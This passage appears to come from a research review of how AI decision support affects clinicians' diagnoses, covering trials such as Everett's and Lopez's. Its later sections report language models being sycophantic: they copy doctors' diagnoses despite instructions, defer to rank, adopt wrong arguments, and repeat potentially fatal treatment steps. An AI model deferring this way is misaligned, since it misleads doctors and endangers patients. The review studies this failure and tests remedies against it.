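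That trust may be misplaced, because what a display highlights and leaves out also influences a doctor. The displays in the experiment marked abnormal findings but not examinations that the team had yet to perform. If a child's blood pressure and pulse look normal on the screen but nobody has examined the abdomen, a doctor might be falsely reassured even though every value shown is correct. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing missing information as well, which the FDA also recommends.

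### Explanations of a biased model

The trauma displays showed facts about the patient. Many other systems are meant to explain the model's reasoning, for example by listing the facts that weighed most heavily or by showing how the prediction would change if one of them were different. In some of the experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong predictions when they had an explanation, and in others they relied on them more. Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when the clinicians consider the explanations poor.

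Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this protection directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

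Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations may have helped a little, but the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, and most of the harm remained. With the unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

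A highlighted X-ray shows where the model found its evidence but not what the model inferred from it, and a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung may look for pneumonia there. If the model used the wrong evidence, the clinician has to recognize the error and then make the diagnosis without the model's help. Doctors who can do both reliably may not need the explanation, and those who need help will have trouble checking it. Selective prediction instead aims to withhold predictions that are likely to mislead.

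The experiment is the most direct test of whether showing clinicians a model's reasons protects them from a bad model, and the protection was weak. Other kinds of explanation might work better. A list of the patient's test results, for example, is easier to verify than a highlighted image, because the doctor can look up each result. The clinicians were also judging written cases, without a patient to examine or a colleague to consult.

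### Sepsis advice that doctors accept in part

In intensive care, researchers often cannot say which decision was right, because doctors treat sepsis in widely different ways and patients can do badly even after the best possible decision. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used software that recommended treatments and explained them when deciding how to treat real patient cases.

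The explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but an explanation can persuade a doctor without helping the doctor check the advice. Still, the clinicians responded in different ways. Some ignored the advice, some trusted it, and others did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant following part of a recommendation while rejecting or postponing another part.

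Suppose the software recommends more intravenous fluid and a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, and the doctor gives the fluid now but decides to reconsider the drug in an hour. A researcher who records only whether the doctor accepted the recommendation has to label this agreement or disagreement, and either label is misleading. The weight-on-advice measure would not help much either, because it measures movement along a single scale.

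Using only part of a recommendation may preserve more of the doctor's judgment than accepting all of it, but the doctor may still choose the wrong parts. The recommendation may also limit which treatments the doctor considers, since a doctor deciding between two suggested treatments may not think of one that the software left out.

Other designers have tried to make the software help at an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues argue that decision support too often supplies a finished answer that competes with the clinician's own, when clinicians also need help forming hypotheses and gathering data. Their sepsis prototype, SepsisLab, shows how uncertain its prediction is and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. When a prediction is uncertain, the doctor can order one of these tests rather than simply accept or reject the prediction. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study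 in which some intensive-care and emergency physicians preferred a summary of the evidence to a risk score that might challenge their authority, but the study did not measure whether the summary improved their decisions.

Software that only recommends tests leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, but it can still affect what the doctor concludes. If it recommends a test for infection but not one for a blood clot in the lung, the doctor may overlook the clot.

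### How a list of symptoms changed an operating team

An experiment with anesthesia teams shows how strongly decision support can affect the way clinicians reach a diagnosis. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) put 14 teams, each with one anesthesiologist and one nurse, in a full-scale operating room simulation. Two minutes into the operation, the patient, a manikin, developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to some anesthetic drugs. The exercise ended when the team ordered dantrolene, the drug that treats it.

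Seven of the fourteen teams could use a prototype called Cassandra. A team had to enter a suspected diagnosis first. Cassandra then displayed the symptoms of that condition, marked those that were present, and listed six alternative diagnoses in order of probability. A researcher in another room updated the display to imitate automatic monitoring.

The teams without Cassandra varied widely in how they worked. Some barely discussed the diagnosis, and many settled on one without ordering a blood gas analysis, a test that makes the diagnosis more reliable. All seven teams with Cassandra ordered the test. Most checked the symptoms one by one, often in the order on the screen, and they discussed more of the alternatives. So the display made the process more consistent, even though it didn't recommend a diagnosis.

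Cassandra also changed who took part. In the teams without it, the anesthesiologist often phoned a senior physician while the nurse heard one side of the call. With Cassandra, nurses could see the reasoning and argue from it. One nurse helped persuade a hesitant anesthesiologist by counting the symptoms marked as present and comparing the total with those for other diagnoses. This made the nurse's opinion harder to ignore, but a count gives a minor symptom the same weight as a decisive one, even though Cassandra lists symptoms in order of importance. Nurses with Cassandra also reported a lower workload, with an average score of 7.7 compared with 10.7 for the other nurses.

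Teams with Cassandra called the senior physician later, mostly to report the diagnosis and ask for more staff. The call was a weak independent check even without Cassandra, because the anesthesiologists had usually made up their minds before they called. Wolf and colleagues found that the conversation influenced the decision in only one of six of these teams.

More careful checking did not speed up diagnosis. Teams with Cassandra took an average of 545 seconds and teams without it took 519, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Times varied less among the teams with Cassandra, but with seven teams in each group, that could also be due to chance.

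The main drawback was that teams with Cassandra were slower to take precautions before the final diagnosis, because they were concentrating on getting the diagnosis right. Teams without it tended to act early on a suspicion, for instance by turning off the anesthetic gas, which can trigger malignant hyperthermia. A team can switch to another drug at little risk while it continues to investigate. Wolf and colleagues drew this conclusion from video recordings and did not report how long the delay was, so its effect on a real patient is unknown.

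### Measuring more than agreement

A study that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed these changes, since every team eventually ordered the right drug. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that much research on clinical AI has this weakness. Experimenters usually measure whether clinicians trust the AI, rely on it, accept its output and perform well on the task the AI was built for. These measures assume that the clinician and the AI do the same job and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer.

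Clinical work often does not fit that description. A doctor may use only part of a recommendation, as the sepsis clinicians did. A program that performs well as a second opinion in an experiment may be useless in a hospital if its advice appears after the doctor has placed an order. Its best use may be one its designers did not plan, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a colleague. Sivaraman and colleagues draw partly on their own experience. They found that the sepsis recommendations largely did not match what intensive-care clinicians expected, and then turned to other ways AI could support those decisions.

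Sivaraman and colleagues would have researchers first decide which behavior matters and then recreate the setting in which it occurs. A study of X-ray software could have radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. Other studies could simulate conversations with patients and within care teams, or examine the clinician's later tasks and final goals. They would still measure trust and reliance where that suits the research question, but as part of the clinician's wider work.

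This position paper offers no experiment to show that the broader measures predict patients' health any better. It also suggests that a wrong diagnosis from an AI may still do good if it leads the doctor to order a test or an early follow-up. But the beginners who worked with the aneurysm program recommended more than twice as many follow-up scans for harmless spots, and those scans would have brought cost and worry with no benefit. A study that follows later actions therefore has to count unnecessary tests as well as useful ones.

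For Cassandra, researchers could record when each team turns off the gas. They could also remove an important symptom from some teams' displays. If those teams all skipped the test for that symptom, they would agree because they were missing the same evidence, even though each had chosen its own diagnosis.

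## Doctor first or AI first: a randomized trial of diagnosis

The anesthesia teams had to enter a suspected diagnosis before Cassandra displayed anything. Everett and colleagues tested both this order and the reverse in a randomized trial with a language model. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 residents and 31 fully qualified doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. In a one-hour online session, each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

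The AI was GPT-4 with no additional training. The researchers gave it long written instructions to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and invite discussion.

### Two ways through the same case

In the clinician-first workflow, doctors began without AI, though they could consult ordinary medical references or search Google. They wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat.

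The model replied with five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. It then produced a synthesis table that listed the candidate diagnoses, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each one, and summarized the evidence on both sides. Doctors could ask the model questions before keeping or revising their original answers.

In the AI-first workflow, doctors pasted in the case and saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. They could also discuss the case with the model, but the synthesis was optional.

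The two groups therefore differed in more than order. Clinician-first doctors were supposed to get a critique of their own answers in every case, but the model left out the synthesis in 10% of their cases. If the critique helps, it could have made the advantage of seeing the AI's answer first look smaller.

### What the doctors scored

Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 75% with conventional resources, 82% in the clinician-first workflow and 85% in the AI-first workflow. Both workflows were clearly better than conventional resources. The three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error runs from 1.7 points in favor of clinician-first to 7.6 in favor of AI-first.

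Fifteen of the 19 points were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence, and the two groups did about equally well on these. On the other four, which were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 16. Because these points are a small share of the total, the advantage adds less than two percentage points to the overall score. It may matter more to patients, because they are treated according to the final diagnosis rather than the list of alternatives.

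The 8.9-point advantage is less certain than its margin of error suggests. The researchers used a test that treats every case as independent, but each doctor contributed about four cases, and one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. They also assigned doctors to a workflow by session, in groups of up to five, rather than individually. Accounting for both would probably widen the margin, and its lower end is already close to zero.

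In the clinician-first group, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after they consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8%). The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point, and some of these may reflect differences in grading, since the graders had to reconcile their scores only when they differed by more than two points. But one point was also the difference between the best diagnosis and a merely plausible one.

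### What the trial could not detect

Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points between the two workflows, about as large as the AI-first workflow's entire 9.9-point gain over conventional resources. The trial could easily have missed a difference of four or five points, which would still matter to a hospital choosing between the workflows. The groups were also small and unequal, with 27 doctors and 108 cases in the AI-first group and 43 doctors and 146 cases in the clinician-first group.

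No group worked entirely without AI. The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the same case a second time. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups on their first attempts.

Both results could still be too favorable if the clinician-first doctors put less effort into their initial answers because they knew help was coming. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) is somewhat reassuring, because doctors with conventional resources had a median score of 74% on the same cases and scoring.

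In that earlier trial, access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the customized workflow. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial, so greater familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

### Different answers to the same case

The model could also suggest different diagnoses to doctors who had pasted in the same case. Everett and colleagues consider this a problem for clinical use but do not say how often it happened.

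A language model's answers can vary, so two doctors who consult it about the same case may be led to different diagnoses. This also weakens the promise of consistency. The variation makes doctors less likely to share the same error, but a patient's diagnosis may depend on which answer the model happened to produce.

Developers can reduce the variation. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PULSE that diagnoses each case several times. It groups answers that mean the same thing, keeps the most frequent ones and searches the medical literature for evidence on each before choosing a diagnosis. This should make the advice more consistent, though a model can make the same mistake on most of its attempts.

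### Other experiments on order

The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues agreed more with the AI when they saw its output from the start. Most of that effect came from non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, AI-first radiologists reported it 76% of the time and clinician-first radiologists 65%. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for urgent findings and relied less on the AI's flags for them.

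Clinician-first radiologists also rated the AI as useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and they rarely changed an answer. The physicians in Everett's trial were more willing to revise. Fourteen of the 43 clinician-first doctors pasted in their answers and asked the model nothing further, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. The physicians may have been more willing to revise because the model gave them a written critique, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence figures.

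In Everett's trial, doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six clinician-first doctors who had not fully followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was harder to attribute to chance.

People can make an accurate early judgment and still abandon it after bad advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt in each as high, medium or low. In the last case, a supposed AI gave the opposite verdict to the one the statements supported.

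Of the participants who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterward. The first group then saw the verdict and had to confirm or change it, and only 43% of their final answers were correct. In the other group, 34% of final answers were correct, a difference small enough to be chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people fully adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 chose "medium", which was also incorrect. Counting only full agreement with the AI would have missed most of these errors. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people who judged first again made better initial judgments, but their answers with the AI's verdict on the screen were not detectably better. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, and that a third party should then settle any disagreement with the AI. Their participants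 were not clinicians, and doctors may defend a diagnosis more firmly than members of the public defend a verdict.

The PULSE experiment suggests the opposite of Fogliato's. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease on their own, then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers together with each case. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the doctors who answered first and 45% to 62% for the others. But the doctors who answered first ended up closer to the AI. The doctor was right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse, in only 6% to 15% of their cases, compared with 12% to 37% for doctors who saw PULSE's answers from the start.

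Huang and colleagues conclude that late advice makes doctors converge on the AI, while early advice leaves them more independent. The experiment only weakly supports this general claim, because the groups were tiny, contained different people, and included residents on only one side of the comparison. The difficulty of the cases could also explain the result. Junior specialists working alone were right only 35% of the time, so many probably had no diagnosis they believed in and were glad to take the AI's. A radiologist who is sure that a dog's lungs are clear has less reason to accept a different answer from the AI. If difficulty is the explanation, answering first helps doctors keep their own judgment mainly when they have some confidence in it.

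### When the model is better than the doctor

Protecting a doctor's judgment may seem pointless if the model's is better. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two coauthors, argues that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at tasks such as diagnosing patients, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. It also argues that people who try to correct the AI are likely to make its results worse. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Those interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

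Everett's trial gives the argument some support. The paper reports the model's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 87% is the better figure to compare with the doctors' 82% and 85% because it comes from the same statistical analysis. The researchers found no significant difference between the model and the doctors who used it, but they scored only 30 of the model's answers, too few to show that the two were equally good. They also graded only the first three of the model's seven next steps without having asked it to put the best ones first, so it may have deserved a higher score. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

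Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, provide a broader test. In September 2026 they reanalyzed 8,723 readings, each a single clinician's judgment of a single case, from one study of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, a skin cancer. For each case they could compare the clinician alone, the clinician with AI and the model alone. They scored the probability that each gave for the disease:

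score = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

The truth is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. If a patient has melanoma, a doctor who puts the chance at 70% scores 0.91, and one who puts it at 90% scores 0.99. The table shows how much higher or lower the assisted clinicians scored than each alternative, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Setting | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
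|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.006 (0.003) | −0.018 (0.006) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.002 (0.003) | −0.014 (0.006) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.019 (0.007) | −0.025 (0.009) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.011 (0.008) | −0.016 (0.007) |
| Melanoma, AI prediction | +0.084 (0.011) | −0.021 (0.011) |
| Melanoma, AI prediction with explanations | +0.071 (0.011) | −0.033 (0.011) |

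In all six settings, assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model alone. Two of the gains over unassisted clinicians, both on chest X-rays with patient history, are small enough to be due to chance. The shortfalls against the model are about two to three times their standard errors, so no single one is overwhelming evidence, but all six are in the same direction. A hospital that compared only doctors with and without AI would conclude that the combination works without learning that the model did better alone.

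In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. They describe the evidence as highly uncertain.

These comparisons also give the model cases that someone has already prepared. In Everett's cases, a person had taken the patient's history, examined the patient and chosen the tests. Everett and colleagues point out that models often train on text that resembles such written cases, which may give them an advantage they would not have in a clinic. The results therefore support the essay's argument more strongly for interpreting information than for collecting it. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave a different answer in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking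 whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' wishes matter, but they don't show that a doctor's involvement improves the diagnosis.

### Using disagreement to find the model's errors

A stronger reply is that somebody has to notice when the model is wrong, and a doctor's separate judgment can help with that even if it is usually worse than the model's. In a hypothetical example, a model and a doctor each answer yes or no on 1,000 cases. The model is right on 900 and the doctor on 750, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 300 cases, which include 75 of the model's 100 errors.

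The model is right in 225 of these 300 disagreements, so the doctor's answer should not automatically prevail. These cases need further review, by a colleague or with another test. To do better than the model alone, that review has to get more than 75% of them right. If it can't, the hospital would do better to follow the model every time, and the essay's argument holds.

Now suppose the doctor sees the model's answer first and accepts it in half of the cases they would otherwise have disputed, regardless of who is right. Only 150 disagreements remain, and they include about 38 of the model's errors instead of 75. The doctor's average accuracy may well have risen, since the model is usually right, but the doctor is now a weaker check on the model. Errors that the doctor and the model share would reduce the benefit further.

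In 4% to 17% of cases, the doctors who saw PULSE's answers from the start were right and PULSE was wrong. The reverse was true in 7% to 24% of cases. The doctors had something to contribute, but they evidently could not tell reliably when to trust their own diagnosis over PULSE's.

To support the reply, researchers would need to know, for each patient, the answer the doctor gave before seeing the model's, the model's answer, the final decision and the correct diagnosis. They could then count how often doctors are right when the model is wrong, and whether that happens less often when the AI goes first. They would also have to show that final decisions made after reviewing disagreements are better than the model's alone. Everett and colleagues report average scores, which are not enough to test either point. The model's answers in their clinician-first group also could not serve as a separate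 opinion, because the model sometimes followed the answers doctors had pasted in.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it so carefully.

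Later scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved other clots, and doctors do not rescan every patient. A hospital could get a clearer answer by hiding the AI's result on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis, then having a panel of specialists review every disagreement and some of the agreements.

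## When the doctor's opinion changes the model's answer

Doctors in the clinician-first group of Everett's trial pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so.

After the trial, Everett and colleagues examined 58 transcripts, 29 from each workflow, covering two of the six cases. They compared the model's diagnoses with the three that clinician-first doctors had written down before using AI. All three appeared in the model's list in 48% of the clinician-first transcripts, but in only one of the 29 AI-first transcripts (3%), where the model had been given only the case. For next steps, such as tests, overlap was complete in 52% of the clinician-first transcripts and 24% of the AI-first ones.

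If the model had worked independently, the figures for the two workflows should have been similar. The sample is small, and the researchers looked for the effect only after noticing signs of it, but a gap of 14 transcripts to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. A language model builds its answer from all the text in the conversation, and an instruction to ignore some of that text doesn't remove it.

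When a model copies the doctor's diagnosis, agreement between them is less informative. Suppose a doctor's leading diagnosis is right for 70 patients out of 100. A model that hasn't seen the diagnosis lists it for 63 of those 70 patients and for 9 of the 30 whose diagnosis is wrong. If the diagnosis is on the model's list, the doctor can be 88% sure of it. If the model sees the diagnosis and copies it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have left it out, the doctor should be only 77% sure.

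*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, found that participants typically formed their own view first and then used a language model to check it. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But if the trainee's question includes the suspected diagnosis, the model's answer is a weaker check than it appears.

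### Measuring what the model takes from the doctor

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight models on 61 real hospital cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published with expert discussions. They ran the models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

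The researchers tested each configuration on every case under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received a list of possible diagnoses and next steps taken from the published discussion, including the correct diagnosis. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They again instructed the model not to mimic the doctor. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they ran each case 20 times per condition.

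One patient had pernicious anemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12. The expert list put this diagnosis second of six and recommended a B12 test. The misleading list left it out but kept the other five, and its recommendations included high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

Content steering is a model's adoption of diagnoses or plans that the clinician supplied, beyond what it would have produced alone. Lopez and colleagues calculate it as a difference:

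content steering = share of the doctor's items in the model's answer after it sees them − share in its answer without them

If the model's answer includes three of a doctor's six diagnoses before it is given the doctor's list and five afterward, content steering is 5/6 − 3/6, or 33 percentage points. Subtracting the 3/6 is necessary because a competent doctor and a competent model will often agree without any copying.

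When the model had not seen the expert list, it shared at least three diagnoses with the list in 65.8% of runs. Once it had seen the list, that share rose to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Average steering on diagnoses ranged from 11 points for one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 49 points for a version of Qwen3, an open model, without extended reasoning.

The effect also appeared with real doctors' answers. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the cases and doctors' answers from Everett's trial, and the share of runs in which the model and the doctor had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. Since the trial asked doctors for three diagnoses, sharing three is close to the complete overlap that Everett and colleagues counted.

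### Who gains and who loses

Content steering measures influence, which can be good or bad. To measure the effect on accuracy, Lopez and colleagues counted how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list. Expert input raised this rate by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The table shows six of the 21 configurations.

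| Configuration | Model alone | After expert list | After misleading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Every configuration improved with the expert list, but the gain does not show that the models reasoned better, because the list contained the correct diagnosis. A program that copied the list would have scored 100%. Models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which copying alone would not explain. But the expert's next steps could reveal the answer, as the B12 test does for pernicious anemia. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish better reasoning from copying.

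The average gain is nearly four times the average loss, but this doesn't show that models should always see the doctor's opinion. The gain occurred when the doctor's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so also finding it on the model's list tells the doctor little. The loss occurred when the doctor had missed the diagnosis and most needed a second opinion.

The loss can be much larger than 5.4 points. In one case from Everett's trial, nine doctors missed the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o listed it in 162 of 180 runs when it was given only the case, but in 4 of 180 when it was also given those doctors' answers. In three other cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis every time, even when it was given doctors' mistaken answers.

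The published cases may also make the models look more resistant than they would be with new patients, because some models may have been trained on those cases. For 17 configurations, Lopez and colleagues could compare cases from before and after the model's training data ended. Without a doctor's input, average accuracy was about the same on both sets, but misleading input lowered it by about five points more on the later cases. The pattern was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not hold for every GPT-5 setting. The later cases may have been easier to get wrong, or the models may have been harder to mislead on the earlier cases because they had memorized the published answers.

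### Harmful recommendations

The misleading lists contained 246 next steps that clinicians rated as potentially harmful, including 27 that could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 21 of those 27 in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 3. Of the steps rated mildly harmful, GPT-4o repeated 90% and Gemini 39%.

These counts include steps that a model might have recommended without the doctor's list. Lopez and colleagues subtracted the model-alone level and found that the list raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most. Gemini still made some of the harmful recommendations, but almost as often without the list. A hospital would need to know both the total overlap and the increase, since a bad recommendation can hurt a patient whether or not it came from the doctor.

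### Arguments, rank and newer models

A doctor may also argue with a model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues had each model give a final diagnosis, then presented it with a doctor's argument for a different one. The argument supported the correct diagnosis when the model had been wrong and a plausible but incorrect one when it had been right.

GPT-4o switched to the doctor's answer 100% of the time when the doctor was right and 97% of the time when the doctor was wrong, so its agreement gave almost no information about whether the doctor was right. GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 86% of runs when the doctor was right and 46% when the doctor was wrong. With reasoning, those rates fell to 26–28% and 6–7%, which made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

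All eight models now have successors, some of which have been tested. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a clinician of a stated rank. When that answer was wrong, the model chose it 5.6% of the time if it came from a medical student and 14.9% of the time if it came from a specialist.

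When a specialist gave a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 74.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 71.4% to 64.9% in the same test. Claude Sonnet 5, the newer model, was more accurate but barely more resistant to the specialist's error. Zhu and colleagues also tested false arguments on GPT-4o. A wrong answer alone overturned 1.2% of its correct answers, and one with a fabricated justification overturned 31.2%. Lopez and colleagues found a much higher rate of 97%, perhaps because the doctors in their study argued for an especially plausible alternative, while Zhu and colleagues used every wrong option.

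In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that the source's rank affects a model's answer. They gave seven mostly small or older models a wrong diagnosis and attributed it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors without medical training. All seven were less accurate when the diagnosis came from clinicians than when it came from neighbors. When the researchers retested GPT-5-mini with wording that differed only in the source, its accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbors (71.8%). Giving more weight to a clinician is sensible in general, but it makes the model a poor check on clinicians' mistakes.

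*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) found larger losses in five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning off. A specialist's wrong opinion reduced accuracy from 53.5–65.0% to 28.5–44.0%. The models' stated confidence was about the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so a dentist could not have used it to spot the errors.

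*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used opinions from simulated patients. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a patient's plausible but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, and most of these changes were to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. Content steering would not capture those changes, because it counts only what the model takes from the other person. Both models were the free versions that the public was most likely to use, so the results may not apply to the companies' strongest models.

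### Keeping the model's opinion separate

Lopez and colleagues tested three remedies that a hospital could use without retraining a model. The first, allowing more reasoning, reduced the loss misleading input caused in GPT-5 from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and in Qwen3 from 11.7 to 3.9. It made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also less likely to accept correct arguments, which is a drawback in a conversation.

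Another remedy is to run the model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% across all configurations. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps. It worked worst for the models that copied most consistently, and GPT-4o still repeated 8 of the 27 potentially fatal steps.

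These figures overstate the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise run the model once. The 32.1% includes every step that appeared in at least one of 20 runs. A step that appears in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of being included, but a doctor who runs the model once has only a 10% chance of seeing it. If a harmful step appears in 80% of runs, the filter raises the doctor's chance of seeing it from 80% to more than 99%.

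The third remedy is to tell the model that the doctor is not confident and might have made errors. Adding this statement restored the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading input. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs with the statement, compared with 67.3% without it and 70.5% when the model worked alone. Describing the doctor in the system's instructions as inexperienced had a similar effect. Harmful steps also became less common, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones in at least one run.

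It is unclear which part of the statement helped, because it also included instructions to give an unbiased analysis and not to let the doctor's reasoning affect the model's conclusions. The model evidently did not follow that last instruction completely, since expert lists helped as much as before, and they would not have helped if it had ignored the doctor. The statement may have made the model more selective about what it accepted from the doctor, which is useful, though the model's answers still weren't independent of the doctor's opinion. That selectivity also shouldn't depend on doctors admitting doubt, because a doctor who has missed a diagnosis may feel quite sure.

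A simpler safeguard is to run the model on the case alone before giving it the doctor's view. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily follow clinicians. The doctor can still answer first, as long as the software sends the model only the case. The software can then save the model's answer, show it to the doctor, and have the model compare the two answers in a separate step. Everett's system could have worked this way if doctors had pasted in only the case and added their answers later.

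Lopez and colleagues warn that the model may still defer to the doctor when it combines their two opinions. The software should therefore keep the model's original answer visible, so the doctor can see whether a diagnosis was dropped when the two were combined. Their experiments do not show that forming the opinions separately fails, because the model was given the doctor's list every time it was supposed to work independently.

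A case description can reflect the doctor's opinion even when it doesn't state a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask about cough and fever, order a chest X-ray and never examine the patient's legs for signs of a clot. The resulting notes will point toward pneumonia even if the doctor deletes the word "pneumonia". The hospital record may also contain diagnoses from earlier doctors, and software that reads the whole record will pass those on to the model. The hospital could get a more independent answer by removing earlier diagnoses from the text and having the model request missing findings before it gives a diagnosis.

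## Making doctors pause: eye specialists and their AI

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output takes time, and doctors in a busy clinic may not want to do it. Researchers in Denmark asked eye specialists about the idea at a hospital where the AI software showed its output from the start.

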